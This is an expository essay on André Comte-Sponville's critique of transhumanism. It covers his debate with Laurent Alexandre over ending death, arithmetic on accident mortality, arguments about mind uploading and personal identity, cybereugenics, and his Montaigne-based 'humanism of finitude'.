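# André Comte-Sponville's critique of transhumanism and the hope of ending death

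## Who is André Comte-Sponville, and what is the quarrel with transhumanism about?

André Comte-Sponville, born in Paris in 1952, is a French philosopher who writes for both specialists and the general public. He is an atheist and a materialist who believes that everything real, including the mind, is matter or a product of matter. He criticises transhumanism, the project of using science and technology to increase human capacities and overcome limits such as illness, ageing and death.

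Like Comte-Sponville, many transhumanists do not believe in God or an immortal soul, and they think the mind depends on the brain. They conclude that death is a technical problem that science may one day solve, whereas he concludes from the same premises that death is part of human life and that people do better to accept it.

### The philosopher and the books

Comte-Sponville studied at the École normale supérieure in Paris, taught full time in a lycée and joined the Sorbonne in 1984. In January of that year he had published *Le mythe d'Icare*, the first volume of the *Traité du désespoir et de la béatitude* (1984–1988), which argues that happiness begins where hope stops. French academic philosophers were then focused on Jacques Derrida, Michel Foucault and psychoanalysis, while Comte-Sponville wrote about Epicurus, Spinoza and the Buddha. He told Sébastien Charles (1998), in *André Comte-Sponville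 ou l'art de l'entre-deux*, that he had feared looking ridiculous. Sarah Kofman, a Sorbonne colleague, wanted to know who this man was who cited Epicurus on every page and wrote nothing on Derrida. The book sold about 5,000 copies in its first year, which surprised its publisher.

Comte-Sponville follows Epicurus, the Greek philosopher of the fourth and third centuries BC, in seeing philosophy as an activity of speech and reasoning that helps people to live happily. He also takes from Epicurus and his Roman follower Lucretius a picture of nature without purpose or providence, in which death is simply the end of the person. When he began to write, his main reference was Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher who identified God with nature. Montaigne, the sixteenth-century author of the *Essays*, took him years to read and became important to him much later, but by 1998 had overtaken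 Spinoza. Comte-Sponville told Charles that he preferred Montaigne because Spinoza had illusions about what his demonstrations proved, and because the *Essays* were the more beautiful book. This change matters to the quarrel with transhumanism because Comte-Sponville answers transhumanism with a quotation from Montaigne.

His atheism is undogmatic in the same way. He thinks there is no God but does not claim to know it, and he holds that philosophy contains reflection and argument but no knowledge of its own. *L'Esprit de l'athéisme* (2006), published in English as *The Book of Atheist Spirituality*, argues that people can have a spiritual life without God. The entry on abbots in his *Dictionnaire philosophique* (2021) has a somewhat similar tone. He sides with Voltaire against the rich clergy of the eighteenth century, then admits to feeling gratitude and nostalgia in empty abbeys such as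 Noirlac and Sénanque.

The dictionary first appeared in 2001, and the 2021 edition, with 2,267 definitions, is nearly twice as long. It sets out Comte-Sponville's philosophy in alphabetical order, on the model of Voltaire's dictionary and the *Définitions* of the philosopher Alain, and limits are a recurring theme. Under "abundance", he denies that any society will ever free itself from scarcity, since that would take either infinite riches or finite desires. Under "absence", he writes that nothing is really missing from the world; there is only the presence of everything, and our inability to be satisfied with it. Both entries suggest how he would view a wish to be more than human, though neither is about transhumanism.

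Montaigne has a book of his own, the *Dictionnaire amoureux de Montaigne* (2020), an admirer's guide to the *Essays* from A to Z.

Comte-Sponville is not himself at ease with mortality. He told Charles that he was deeply marked by death and anguish, that he had lost a young daughter, and that he had needed philosophy because he had no gift for happiness. Readers of his early books had written to him as if he were a sage, and he published the more personal essays of *Impromptus* (1996) partly to correct them.

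### Transhumanism and posthumanism

The definitions Comte-Sponville uses appear in his foreword to Jean-Michel Besnier (2023), *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*. Besnier is a philosopher who has written at length on science and technology. The Institut Diderot, a Paris think tank whose director general was then Comte-Sponville, invited Besnier to lecture and published the lecture as a booklet in May 2023, along with the audience's questions.

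According to the foreword, transhumanism means using science and technology to increase our physical, sensory and mental capacities to the point of transforming either the human condition or, more ambitiously, human nature itself. Transforming the human condition would eliminate illness, disability, old age and death, but the people freed from them would still be human beings. Transforming human nature would produce a new species, whose members might be cyborgs filled with electronics, "bionic" beings (the booklet's word for people with a modified genome), or even programs with no body.

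Comte-Sponville says that usage has not settled how posthumanism differs from transhumanism. He adopts a proposal from Besnier based on the prefixes. "Trans" suggests a transition, so transhumanism begins as soon as someone sets out to augment the human being. "Post" suggests what comes afterwards, once humanity has crossed its own limit and become something else. On this reading, posthumanism is the last stage of transhumanism, and posthumanists hope that enough improvement will produce another species, or something that is not even alive, which will replace us.

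In the discussion after the lecture, Comte-Sponville said the proposed distinction was less clear than he would have liked and asked for a definition of each word. Besnier answered that transhumanists watch for signs of a passage towards an augmented human being, and that their guiding text is a report delivered to the United States government in 2003 on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Posthumanists, he said, are more often philosophers, visionaries and science-fiction writers who think about the moment when everything changes. But he added that transhumanists are posthumanists too, insofar as they mean to bring that moment about. On this account, the boundary depends on what a person hopes for, so two people who fund the same laboratory could fall on different sides of it.

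Philosophers also use "posthumanism" for a set of values meant to succeed traditional humanism. Besnier first met the word in that sense in a 1999 lecture by the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argued that humanism had rested on books and on letters between educated readers, and was out of date in a digital age. Some ecological thinkers, including Donna Haraway, are also called posthumanists, though they seek a bond with animals, plants and the rest of nature as well as with technology. The journalist Ariel Kyrou objected from the audience that such thinkers respect limits while transhumanists want to abolish them. Comte-Sponville granted the difference, but thought that most people in both camps shared an antihumanism, a readiness to see humanity disappear without regret. From here on, "posthumanism" means the hope or expectation that another kind of being will replace humanity.

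### Repair and enhancement

At the same event, Michel Hannoun, a doctor and former member of parliament, raised the point that if transhumanism begins with augmenting people, it may seem to have begun long ago. He had a hip prosthesis, glasses, implants and stents, and already felt like an augmented man, but he was not a transhumanist.

Besnier answered that Hannoun was a repaired man. Glasses and an artificial hip restore abilities that human beings naturally have, so the wearer still lives within the norms of the species. Enhancement gives a person abilities outside those norms. Examples would include drugs that let someone go without sleep for days, shark genes that made a person sensitive to electrical waves, or bat genes that allowed navigation by echo. Exoskeletons are a first, still crude example. A pacemaker comes close to the line because it works on its own inside the body, but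 it only keeps an existing mechanism going.

The distinction is a reply to the common argument that anyone who wears glasses has already accepted the transhumanist programme. It is less helpful with ageing. Suppose a treatment gave a woman of ninety the body she had at thirty. This would be repair, because it would restore abilities she had lost, but also enhancement, because it would place her outside the norm of a species whose members all grow old. Radical life extension, the lengthening of life far beyond its present maximum, raises the same problem, and the booklet does not resolve it. Besnier does concede that the distinction is becoming harder to maintain in practice. He observes that doctors increasingly speak of repairing patients where they used to speak of caring for them, and he expects people to use repair as a way to introduce enhancement.

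The distinction is Besnier's. Comte-Sponville does not use it in his foreword, where the question is whether to "surpass" humanity.

### The French debate

Transhumanism went from obscure to fashionable in France within a few years. By January 2018, according to Stanislas Deprez in *Humain, transhumain* (2018), there were too many radio and television programmes, special issues and books on it to count, and everybody knew that Google wanted to kill death. This referred to Calico, the company Google set up to work on ageing.

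The best-known advocate is Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and entrepreneur who announced the death of death in *La mort de la mort* (2011). Enguerrand de Lorgeril, in *L'homme du futur* (2020), describes him as a teacher of transhumanism who thinks it inevitable yet claims a critical distance from it. In December 2017, on the France Culture programme *Répliques*, Alexandre asked whether there was a middle way between the "psychopathic and megalomaniac" vision of the big technology companies and the religious teaching that we should accept our lot and our death. The philosopher Luc Ferry, a former education minister, is even more guarded. In *La Révolution transhumaniste* (2016) and later texts, he defends the effort to lengthen human life but dismisses immortality and the copying of minds onto computers as posthumanist fantasies. Ferry is also an old friend and debating partner of Comte-Sponville's.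 Their joint book, *La sagesse des modernes* (1998), came out of a seminar in which they discussed ten questions, one a month, and each wrote a paper on every question.

Their opponents include Besnier, who debated often with Alexandre and wrote a book with him in 2016, and Olivier Rey, a mathematician and philosopher at the national research centre CNRS, who debated Alexandre on *Répliques*. Rey called his 2018 book on transhumanism *Leurre et malheur* ("lure and misfortune"). In a foreword to Rey (2019), *L'avenir du transhumanisme*, published by the Institut Diderot, Dominique Lecourt wrote that the very idea of a human condition now seemed struck by planned obsolescence. For Besnier (2026), the quarrel concerns birth as much as death. He argues that transhumanists see birth negatively because it is a sign of our finitude, our limits in body, power and time, since nobody chooses to be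 born or what to be born as.

Comte-Sponville is a critic of transhumanism, but he does not fit into Alexandre's division of the debate. Alexandre treats the acceptance of death as a religious teaching, whereas Comte-Sponville accepts death because he has no religion and expects nothing after it.

### What Comte-Sponville has said about it, and where

None of his major books takes transhumanism as its subject. He has dealt with it, or with something close to it, on these occasions:

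- **Between 2011 and 2023:** a debate with Laurent Alexandre about *La mort de la mort*. Comte-Sponville described the exchange in 2023, without giving its date.
- **Between late 2022 and May 2023:** an article on ChatGPT that the business magazine *Challenges* asked him for. He had ChatGPT write a version and found it very flat but not stupid. It troubled him that a program with no consciousness behind it could do the job. The topic is artificial intelligence, and touches transhumanism only at the edge.
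- **2023:** two contributions to the discussion of Besnier's lecture. In the first he spoke about antihumanism. In the second he asked for the definitions, raised the case of ChatGPT, told the story of the debate with Alexandre, and suggested that transhumanism might come down to a hatred of the body.
- **May 2023:** the foreword to the booklet, five pages long, and his fullest statement in print.

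This small body of text contains no developed theory of transhumanism, though Comte-Sponville also lectures and broadcasts, so he may have said more elsewhere. The foreword needs some care as evidence because he wrote it as a host introducing his guest, Besnier. Much of it summarises Besnier with approval, including the claim that transhumanists are not heirs of the Enlightenment. Comte-Sponville's own additions are a comparison with Nietzsche's superhuman, some questions about who would decide on humanity's successor and for whose benefit, the word "cybereugenics", and the closing page on Montaigne. The suggestion about hatred of the body was put to the speaker as a question during the discussion.

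Comte-Sponville holds that no medical progress can make a living body immortal, and he suspects that the wish to escape death by leaving the body behind comes from refusing to accept the body and its limits. He thinks surpassing humanity is becoming less and less impossible, so people will have to decide, as individuals and through politics and law, whether they want it. He argues for a "humanism of finitude", which means living a human life well, as Montaigne advised, and giving up the ambition to be something more.

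## Can technology end death?

Comte-Sponville argued in a debate with the doctor Laurent Alexandre that medicine cannot make a living body immortal. He recounted the debate after Besnier's lecture.

### The debate with Laurent Alexandre

As Comte-Sponville tells it, Alexandre said that people would stop dying. Comte-Sponville called this silly, because whatever progress medicine makes, a man will still die if he burns alive, drowns or takes a bullet in the head. Alexandre then fell back on the claim that the only way to be truly immortal was to dematerialise. When Comte-Sponville asked what that meant, Alexandre said that someone takes the program in your brain, turns it into digital files and puts them on the cloud, and then you are immortal. This proposed transfer of a mind from brain to computer is usually called uploading.

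This account comes from one party's memory. Besnier did not question it and remarked that all transhumanists say the same. He had also heard Alexandre tell someone that not wanting to be immortal proved they were depressed. Two people remember Alexandre defending immortality in public, though both are opponents.

In print Alexandre is more careful. According to the publisher's description of Alexandre (2011), *La mort de la mort*, life expectancy will probably at least double this century, and the book sets out the debate without taking sides. In an undated interview, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*, he distances himself somewhat from the transhumanists and attributes the plan to "kill death" to Google. He forecasts that living 200 years will soon be commonplace and that some people may reach a thousand. The prologue to Alexandre and Besnier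 (2016), *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?*, which both men signed, mentions an indefinite extension of life expectancy, but only "for some".

The publisher's description of Alexandre (2024), *ChatGPT va nous rendre immortels*, comes closest to the uploading reply. It presents a world in which physical death hardly matters because mind, emotions and memories live on in "dematerialised" form. This makes Comte-Sponville's story plausible, but he attacked a more extreme position than Alexandre usually endorses in public. The difference matters because an argument against immortality may not apply to a life of several centuries.

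### What accidents rule out

People would still die in accidents even if medicine ended ageing and disease. Suppose, for illustration, that each person ran a 1 in 2,000 risk of a fatal accident every year. The chance of surviving *n* years would then be 0.9995 to the power *n*. The average remaining life would be 2,000 years, and half of the population would be dead after about 1,386 years.

| Further years | Share still alive |
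|---|---|
| 200 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 1,386 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% |

If people did not age but other causes of death kept the average life to 2,000 years, the chance of surviving 100,000 years would be less than one in a billion billion. Halving the risk would double the average life to 4,000 years, but everyone would still die. Comte-Sponville is therefore right that ending ageing would not end death.

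As long as some fixed yearly risk of a fatal accident remains, however small, death is certain in the long run. If the risk kept falling fast enough, some people could escape accidents forever. For example, if it halved every century without end, about 90% of the population would never have one. But this would require fires, floods, wars and murders to dwindle towards nothing, which medicine cannot bring about.

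None of this counts against radical life extension. On the same assumptions, nine people in ten would live another 200 years and most would live another thousand, so deaths from fire, drowning and gunshots don't refute Alexandre's published forecasts. Whether such a long life would be good is a separate question, and whether it is possible depends on biology.

Alexandre's case that technology can end death rests largely on past trends. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that a person who ages by a year comes only nine months closer to death. The idea is that life expectancy has been rising by about three months a year, so if the gain ever reached twelve months a year, death would stop getting closer. But the usual figure is life expectancy at birth, and much of its historical rise came from saving infants and children, which does not lengthen the life of someone who is already eighty.

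Laurent Alexandre had a sharper exchange with Jean-François Toussaint, a professor of medicine whose research institute, IRMES, had published a study of the limits of longevity. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une étude « absurde », selon le Dr Laurent Alexandre*, Alexandre accepted that the present barriers to life expectancy are real, but compared the study to an 1830 prediction that nobody would ever travel over land faster than a galloping horse. Toussaint replied, in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une réfutation non scientifique, selon le Pr Jean-François Toussaint*, that electronic chips will not replace living matter, and that Alexandre overlooked the harm new technologies can do to health and longevity. Alexandre's comparison is a fair warning against treating today's limit as permanent, but it gives no reason to think that anyone has found a way past it.

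Research in 2025 and 2026 had not found it either. In September 2025 the journal *Cell Reports Medicine* published a study of Maria Branyas, who was the oldest living person when she died in 2024, aged 117. *Maria Branyas* (2026), from the French news site Actu Alt Plus, reports that her telomeres, the protective ends of the chromosomes, were badly worn, yet her DNA looked about 23 years younger than she was. Two common measures of biological age gave opposite readings in the same woman. *Rentosertib et âge biologique* (2026), from the same site, reports early results from a trial of rentosertib, a drug designed with AI. In one arm of the trial, tests based on blood proteins gave ages up to 3.46 years below patients' real ages. It would take many years of follow-up to show whether a younger reading in the blood means a longer life. The longest human life on record is still that of Jeanne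 Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

### Would the copy be the same person?

Uploading is supposed to avoid the accident problem by doing without the body. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted at a congress in 2013 that people would upload their entire minds in just over thirty years and become "digitally immortal". The paper *Silicon soul* quotes this prediction, calls the idea a vain dream in its subtitle, and argues that biology and neuroscience are better placed than computer science to judge whether it makes sense.

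The first difficulty is specifying what the computer would have to copy. In CNRS Le Journal's *Peut-on télécharger son esprit ?*, the neuroscientist Gregor Thut says that to recreate a person's sense of self, engineers would have to reproduce the circuits for at least memory, consciousness and the feeling of being one with one's body. Memory alone is several systems, each spread over wide networks in the brain. Alexandre's phrase "program in your brain" suggests something more like a file, already separate from the machine that runs it. The feeling of being one with a body poses a particular problem for a project meant to leave the body behind, although engineers might give the upload a robotic or simulated one.

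Even if engineers solved these problems and built a conscious machine with a man's memories, character and sense of humour, it would still be unclear whether he had survived. If the scan did not harm him, he would exist alongside his copy and would still die. If the engineers made two copies, they could not both be him, because they would be two individuals who would go on to have different experiences. Destroying the original during the scan would prevent him from existing alongside his copy, but it is hard to see how killing him could turn a copy into him.

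In his lecture, Besnier illustrates the same point with a story about Günther Anders, a twentieth-century philosopher of technology. Anders met a dying man who asked whether doctors could preserve him like tinned fruit or find a spare man to replace him. Anders thought that people had begun to envy manufactured goods, which are always replaceable, and to resent being unique and therefore mortal. A spare light bulb is as good as the old one because nobody cares which bulb gives the light. A spare man would be of some use to the dying man's employer, and perhaps to his family, but would not save the dying man's life.

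A religious critic could reply that the machine has copied everything except the soul, but Comte-Sponville is a materialist and cannot give that answer. If a copy reproduced everything relevant in the brain, he could not say that it lacked anything, so he needs another reason why this particular living brain matters.

Materialism does not rule out uploading a mind to a computer. Some materialists think that a mind is a pattern of activity that any suitable material could carry, as a tune can be played on a piano or a guitar. Others think that it is a biological process, more like digestion, which a computer can model but not carry out. Uploading requires the first view. In his remarks about transhumanism, Comte-Sponville treats the story of minds uploaded to the cloud as obviously absurd and does not say why he would reject that view.

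The best reply in defence of uploading proposes replacing the brain gradually instead of scanning it. Suppose surgeons replace one of a woman's brain cells with an electronic part that does exactly the same job. She notices nothing. They replace another, and continue for years while she works, argues and remembers her childhood, until no living cell is left. She never seems to die and be replaced by a copy. Her body has also been replacing its matter all her life, and nobody thinks she died as a result. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended gradual uploading along these lines. A materialist who believes he is the person he was forty years ago already accepts that someone can survive a large change of material, provided that the organisation continues.

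This is a serious argument, and a materialist cannot dismiss it as a fantasy about souls. But it assumes that the electronic parts would preserve consciousness as well as behaviour, which is what the two kinds of materialist disagree about. It also describes something quite different from files on the cloud. Once the woman's mind runs on electronics, someone could copy it, and the puzzle about the two copies would return.

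Some defenders of uploading drop the claim that the upload would be the same person. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, and that this could be worth having even if the later person is not strictly the same person. On that view, an upload might be nearly as good as survival. This may persuade people who care about finishing a book or bringing up their children, but it will probably be less comforting to those who are afraid of ceasing to exist, since they fear that they themselves will not be there.

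Even a successful upload would be stored on physical machines, which need electricity and can burn. Backups would help a great deal. If three sites each had an independent 1 in 2,000 risk of destruction every year, all three would fail in the same year about once in eight billion years. In practice the risks would not be independent, because a war, a software fault or the company's bankruptcy could affect every site at once. Backups also save the person only if a restored copy is the person, so Alexandre's answer to the bullet depends on the argument about identity.

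### ChatGPT and the missing consciousness

In the same contribution, Comte-Sponville also described asking ChatGPT for a love poem for his wife, giving her age and tastes. He found the result no masterpiece, but not absurd either. He said that ChatGPT has no consciousness and so can neither read nor write, yet "il fait le travail" (it does the job).

He asked Besnier to explain the distinction between signs and signals. Besnier answered that a sign invites another sign in return, as in conversation, whereas a signal calls for a reaction, as a red light makes a driver stop. ChatGPT works out which word is likely to come next, so in Besnier's view it handles words as signals and only seems to mean something. This explains how the program produces its sentences, but not how a reader could tell from the sentences alone whether anyone meant them.

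Comte-Sponville's point that a program can write with nobody behind it bears directly on uploading, though he did not make the connection himself. Suppose a program in the cloud wrote like him, remembered his childhood and composed love poems for his wife. Her evidence that he was still there would be that the program did these things, but by his own account a program could do them with nobody there. Better writing would not settle the matter, so the argument does not depend on how flat ChatGPT's writing was in 2023. A defender of uploading can reply that ChatGPT learned from human texts, while an upload would reproduce the workings of one human brain, which is a much better reason to believe that it is conscious. But it is a better reason only for someone who already thinks that the workings matter and the living tissue does not.

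Some transhumanists don't mind the possible loss of consciousness. Besnier recalled a meeting in Paris where a speaker, James Hughes as far as he could remember, urged people to become more like machines. A woman in the audience objected that human beings are conscious. The speaker threw up his arms, said "alas!", and explained that consciousness had become an obstacle and would have to go. His programme would not help a person who hopes to go on experiencing life.

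### Is transhumanism a hatred of the body?

The cloud led Comte-Sponville to suspect, more broadly, that transhumanism is in essence a kind of hatred of the body, and so of death, finitude, and even sex, since nobody chooses their sex. He put this to Besnier as a question. He also drew a parallel with changing gender, which Claude Habib, a professor of literature, had discussed in an earlier talk at the Institut Diderot. Comte-Sponville thought that wanting to create one's own gender presupposes the same refusal of the body.

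Some of the writers Besnier discusses do fit the description. Jean-Michel Truong imagines an evolution that gradually frees consciousness from the weight of the body. Pierre Lévy, a theorist of digital culture and a friend of Besnier's, considers losing one's bodily existence in cyberspace the greatest enjoyment. Besnier finds no appreciation of the body among transhumanists.

A person can, however, want a different body without hating having one. Someone who takes hormones or has surgery to change gender goes to great trouble to live in a body that feels like their own. That is hard to describe as a refusal of bodily life, and it is close to the opposite of wanting to become a file. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg's "morphological freedom", the freedom to reshape one's own body with technology, likewise requires a body to reshape. Comte-Sponville might answer that these people refuse the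 body as given. But rejecting something given is much weaker than hating it, and by that standard a person who has a birth defect corrected would also be refusing the body.

The charge is weaker still against radical life extension. According to a transhumanist text quoted in the French thesis *Transhumanisme et héritage prométhéen*, transhumanists want to live longer so they can do, learn and feel more. People can hate death because they enjoy eating, walking and making love, and these people want to keep their bodies going. Comte-Sponville infers hatred of death from hatred of the body, but the reverse inference fails.

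Comte-Sponville's own story also points to a different motive. Alexandre began with medicine, which looks after bodies, and turned to the cloud only when Comte-Sponville reminded him that fire and bullets could still kill. He seems to have wanted mainly to avoid death, and to have given up the body because avoiding death required it. The suspicion is more convincing when confined to people who demand a guarantee against death. Every living body can die, so no living body can satisfy them, however young or strong medicine makes it.

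## Should human beings try to go beyond human limits?

Technology might greatly extend human powers without ever ending death, so people still have to decide how much of the transhumanist programme they want. In his foreword to Besnier, Comte-Sponville argues that people have a choice, and he recommends that they stay human. He does not predict that enhancement will fail or think that nature forbids it.

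### Nietzsche's superhuman

Comte-Sponville describes posthumanism as an old idea with new technical content. The idea is Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, or superhuman, which the prophet Zarathustra announces in the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. Zarathustra tells a crowd that man exists only so that something may surpass him, and that the superhuman will find human beings laughable or painfully embarrassing, as human beings find the ape. Laurent Alexandre uses a similar image. According to Besnier, Alexandre thinks people must catch the train of artificial intelligence or stay on the platform as the "chimpanzees of the future".

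Comte-Sponville imagines someone asking why humans shouldn't go beyond their limits if the change is for the better. He asks in reply who will decide, and by which values, especially if people must first overturn all their values, as Nietzsche wanted. He also asks who will benefit if the change requires what Nietzsche called a new species of philosophers and leaders.

The most fundamental question is about values. To call a change an improvement, people need a standard, and a successor species might not share ours. Suppose engineers designed beings who felt neither love nor grief and worked all day in perfect contentment. We would think they had lost most of what makes life worth living, and they would consider us slow and unstable. It is hard to see who could settle the disagreement. The further a change departs from human life, the harder it is to call it an improvement. A drug that prevents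 dementia doesn't raise this problem, because the people who would take it already value their memories.

The comparison with Nietzsche is less secure. Some transhumanists claim him as an ancestor, but Sorosina (2022), in *L'humanisme du dernier homme*, argues that everything in his philosophy makes him their opponent. The prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* supports this view. Zarathustra calls the superhuman the meaning of the earth and urges his listeners to stay faithful to the earth, which fits poorly with a plan to live on as data in a computer. He also describes with contempt the "last man", who wants comfort and safety and lives longest of all, and someone who hopes for 150 healthy years has more in common with this figure than with the superhuman.

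Comte-Sponville grants that posthumanism today owes less to Nietzsche than to rapid scientific progress. His remarks about overturned values and new leaders therefore count only against transhumanists who want those things, but his basic questions do not depend on Nietzsche.

### Cybereugenics

Comte-Sponville describes posthumanism as a new kind of eugenics, which he suggests calling "cybereugenics", but he does not define it further. Eugenics usually means trying to improve a population by controlling who is born, and the word recalls the forced sterilisations and murders of the twentieth century. An adult who chooses a brain implant is doing something quite different.

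After the lecture, a member of the audience asked whether posthumanism was a modernised Nazism. Besnier saw some resemblance in the wish for a new man, but pointed out that transhumanists do not propose state eugenics. Most are libertarians who consider the state obsolete. He preferred the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's term "liberal eugenics", which describes companies selling biotechnology like any other consumer product and the rich using it to improve themselves. Michel Hannoun, the doctor with the artificial hip, worried that whoever makes the parts could decide which types of people to produce and for which jobs.

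Luc Ferry (2023), in *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?*, accepts the charge of eugenics "in a sense", but says that the aim is the exact opposite of that of the old eugenics. He argues that the genetic lottery is blind and unjust, and that medicine would correct its results instead of eliminating the people who lose. He sees this as a move from chance to choice, and compares it to the change from arranged marriages to marriages for love.

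This is a good answer to the comparison with Nazism, but it does not settle who chooses. The comparison with marrying for love works for an adult who chooses a treatment, but a child whose parents pick its genes has chosen nothing, much like a bride in an arranged marriage. Habermas raised a related objection when he asked how a clone could become autonomous if someone else had programmed it. Ferry could answer that the genetic lottery gives the child no choice either, and that nobody will resent having been spared a fatal disease. This answer is convincing for diseases, but less so for temperament or musical talent, where parents may be pleasing themselves.

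Ferry also hopes that enhancement will reduce natural inequalities, as the welfare state has reduced social ones. But if only the rich could afford it, they would gain a biological advantage on top of their social one. Ferry says he distrusts companies powerful enough to escape political control, and he wants the law to regulate enhancement. He and Comte-Sponville are closer here than their views of transhumanism suggest.

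### The handful and the fist

Comte-Sponville's own answer begins with Montaigne, whose *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, chapter 12 of the second book of the *Essays*, is a long attack on human confidence in reason. Near the end, Montaigne quotes Seneca's remark that man is a vile and abject thing if he does not rise above humanity, and calls it a good saying and a useful desire, but absurd. In the French text, *Les Essais − Livre II*, he writes that nobody can make the handful bigger than the fist or the armful bigger than the arm, or stride further than their legs will stretch, and that hoping to do so is "impossible and monstrous".

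Comte-Sponville says it is less and less true that going beyond human limits is impossible. He says it is for us to decide whether it is monstrous, individually as a matter of morality and together through politics and law, if possible on a world scale.

This is a large concession, because Comte-Sponville can no longer rest his case on a technical barrier or on a human nature that nobody can change. Since he sees no purpose in nature, he also cannot say that nature meant us to keep our limits. His case now rests on a judgement about what is worth wanting. No scientific advance can refute that judgement, but people who want other things have no obligation to share it.

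Comte-Sponville had made a similar division in *Le capitalisme est-il moral ?* (2004). There he argues that science and technology deal with what is possible, and that law and morality have to set outside limits on what people do with those possibilities. Biologists may learn how to clone a human being, but they cannot determine from biology whether they should do it.

The word "monstrous" also needs an argument. In a later chapter of the same book, about a child born joined to a headless twin, Montaigne himself observes that people call things unnatural when they are only unusual. A woman of 150 with the health of a thirty-year-old would certainly be unusual, but that alone would not make her monstrous.

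The joke about the handful can also be read in a way that keeps "impossible" true. A handful is whatever a hand can hold, so someone with a bigger hand can hold more, but still only a handful. At the end of the *Essays*, Montaigne jokes that even on stilts we must walk with our own legs. Similarly, enhanced people would have wider limits than ours but would still have to learn to live within them. Comte-Sponville could have used this argument against anyone who expects technology to abolish finitude, but it gives no reason to refuse enhancement.

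His quotation also leaves out the end of the chapter, where Montaigne says that man will rise if God lends him a hand, by giving up his own means and letting heavenly ones lift him. He adds that only Christian faith, not Stoic virtue, can hope for such a "divine and miraculous metamorphosis", in the English version. Readers have long disagreed about how sincere Montaigne's piety is, but as the text stands, he condemns only the wish to rise above humanity by human strength.

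An atheist can accept the criticism of human pride but not the appeal to God's help. He also can't use one of Montaigne's reasons for being content with human life, that God gave it to us and we wrong him if we refuse or disfigure the gift. As an atheist, Comte-Sponville needs a reason that doesn't depend on God.

### Playing the man well

Comte-Sponville bases his humanism of finitude on Montaigne's sentence that nothing is so beautiful and legitimate as "faire bien l'homme", to play the man well. The booklet cites it as III, 3, but it comes from III, 13, "Of Experience", the last chapter of the *Essays*. Comte-Sponville argues that people should try to understand the value of living a human life well, rather than try to surpass or abolish man. He calls this true humanism and the opposite of barbarism, including barbarism that is technical or claims to be scientific.

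The life Montaigne recommends includes courage. His model in this chapter is Socrates, who walked barefoot on ice and endured hunger, prison and poison, but also played games with nuts and rode a hobby-horse with children. Montaigne thinks that a great soul knows how to set its own limits, and that our most savage illness is to despise our being. This view is enough for an atheist, because a person can find human life good without believing that anyone gave it to us.

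Other passages in the chapter, which Comte-Sponville does not quote, are even closer to the modern debate. The Greek seer Epimenides was said to have a drug that took away his appetite and kept him alive. Montaigne did not want it, because he did not want a life without eating and drinking. He had even arranged to be woken at night so that he could enjoy being asleep, whereas some people today would like a drug that lets them go days without sleep.

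Montaigne was also amused by Alexander the Great's fancies about becoming immortal. When an oracle placed Alexander among the gods, his officer Philotas questioned who would benefit. He wrote to congratulate Alexander, but said he pitied the men who would have to live with and obey someone not content with the measure of a man.

### The charge of antihumanism

Comte-Sponville went further and accused most posthumanists and radical ecologists of antihumanism. As an ecological example, he cited Yves Paccalet's *L'humanité disparaîtra, bon débarras !* (2006; "Humanity will disappear, good riddance!"), though he said it was not a bad book. Besnier had explained the attitude by saying that transhumanists tend to find human beings inadequate and many ecologists find them harmful.

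Comte-Sponville also said that, unfortunately, many ecologists are afraid of technology, so he does not oppose technology itself. In transhumanism, he objects to the hope that something else will take our place, not to ordinary medicine.

The charge fits Paccalet's title, but Comte-Sponville offered no evidence that it fits most members of either group. Besnier's reply to Ariel Kyrou suggests a narrower description of the ecologists. Thinkers such as Bruno Latour, he said, want to be done with the human being as a predator cut off from nature. People can give up that way of living, or that picture of themselves, without dying out. Herbrechter (2025), in *Vers la deconstruction du transhumanisme*, describes a "critical posthumanism" that has developed from feminist, decolonial and ecological ideas since the 1990s. He says it is opposed to transhumanism and is not an antihumanism. Its supporters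 criticise humanism as a doctrine, which is different from welcoming the end of humanity.

Posthumanists who expect another species to replace us could describe it as our heir. Parents hope their children will be healthier and cleverer than they are, and nobody accuses them of hating their own generation. But parents share a human life with their children, so they know roughly what their children will enjoy and suffer. It is much less clear what we could leave to a program with no body, and if the program had no consciousness, there would be nobody to inherit anything.

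### Ferry, Hottois and the moderate version

Ferry rejects posthumanist fantasies himself, but he complains that critics of transhumanism concentrate on immortality and mind uploading because grotesque ideas are easy to refute. The transhumanism he defends would add enhancement to ordinary medicine, mainly to keep people young and healthy to 130, 140 or even 150. He thinks we die just as we are starting to be a little less stupid, so a longer life would give people more time to improve.

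Ferry claims only that more time would give people the chance to become wiser. Not everyone would become wiser, and tyrants would stay in power longer. But Comte-Sponville's own life is a point in Ferry's favour, since Montaigne became important to him only after years of reading.

Much of the foreword does not apply to this programme. Comte-Sponville writes that transhumanists dream of getting rid of language, the body and even consciousness, but a person of 140 who still talks, eats and falls in love has kept all three. Some transhumanists do have this dream. Besnier's example for language is Kevin Warwick, a British researcher who experiments with implanted chips and hopes that direct communication between brains will replace speech, which he blames for lies and disagreement.

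Besnier denies that transhumanists are heirs of the Enlightenment because they want a break with humanity, whereas Enlightenment thinkers wanted steady progress. This argument is more plausible for posthumanists than for Ferry. In the 1790s the philosopher Condorcet predicted that human beings would never become immortal but that their average lifespan would keep increasing without any limit we could name. Comte-Sponville is sure that the transhumanist project would have frightened Diderot, but in *D'Alembert's Dream* Diderot's characters wonder whether humanity is only a passing species and discuss breeding goat-men to work as servants.

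Ferry also denies that nature is sacred or a moral model. He says that nature, left to itself, eliminates the weak, as when lions eat an antelope with a broken leg, and that pensions and free health care are unnatural. Comte-Sponville does not think that God or nature has fixed our limits, though Ferry's reply is fair to those who do. The two mainly disagree about what humanism requires. De Lorgeril quotes Ferry's support for a "second humanism", according to which human beings, unlike animals, are not imprisoned in a natural programme. On that view, it is very human to go beyond what nature gave us.

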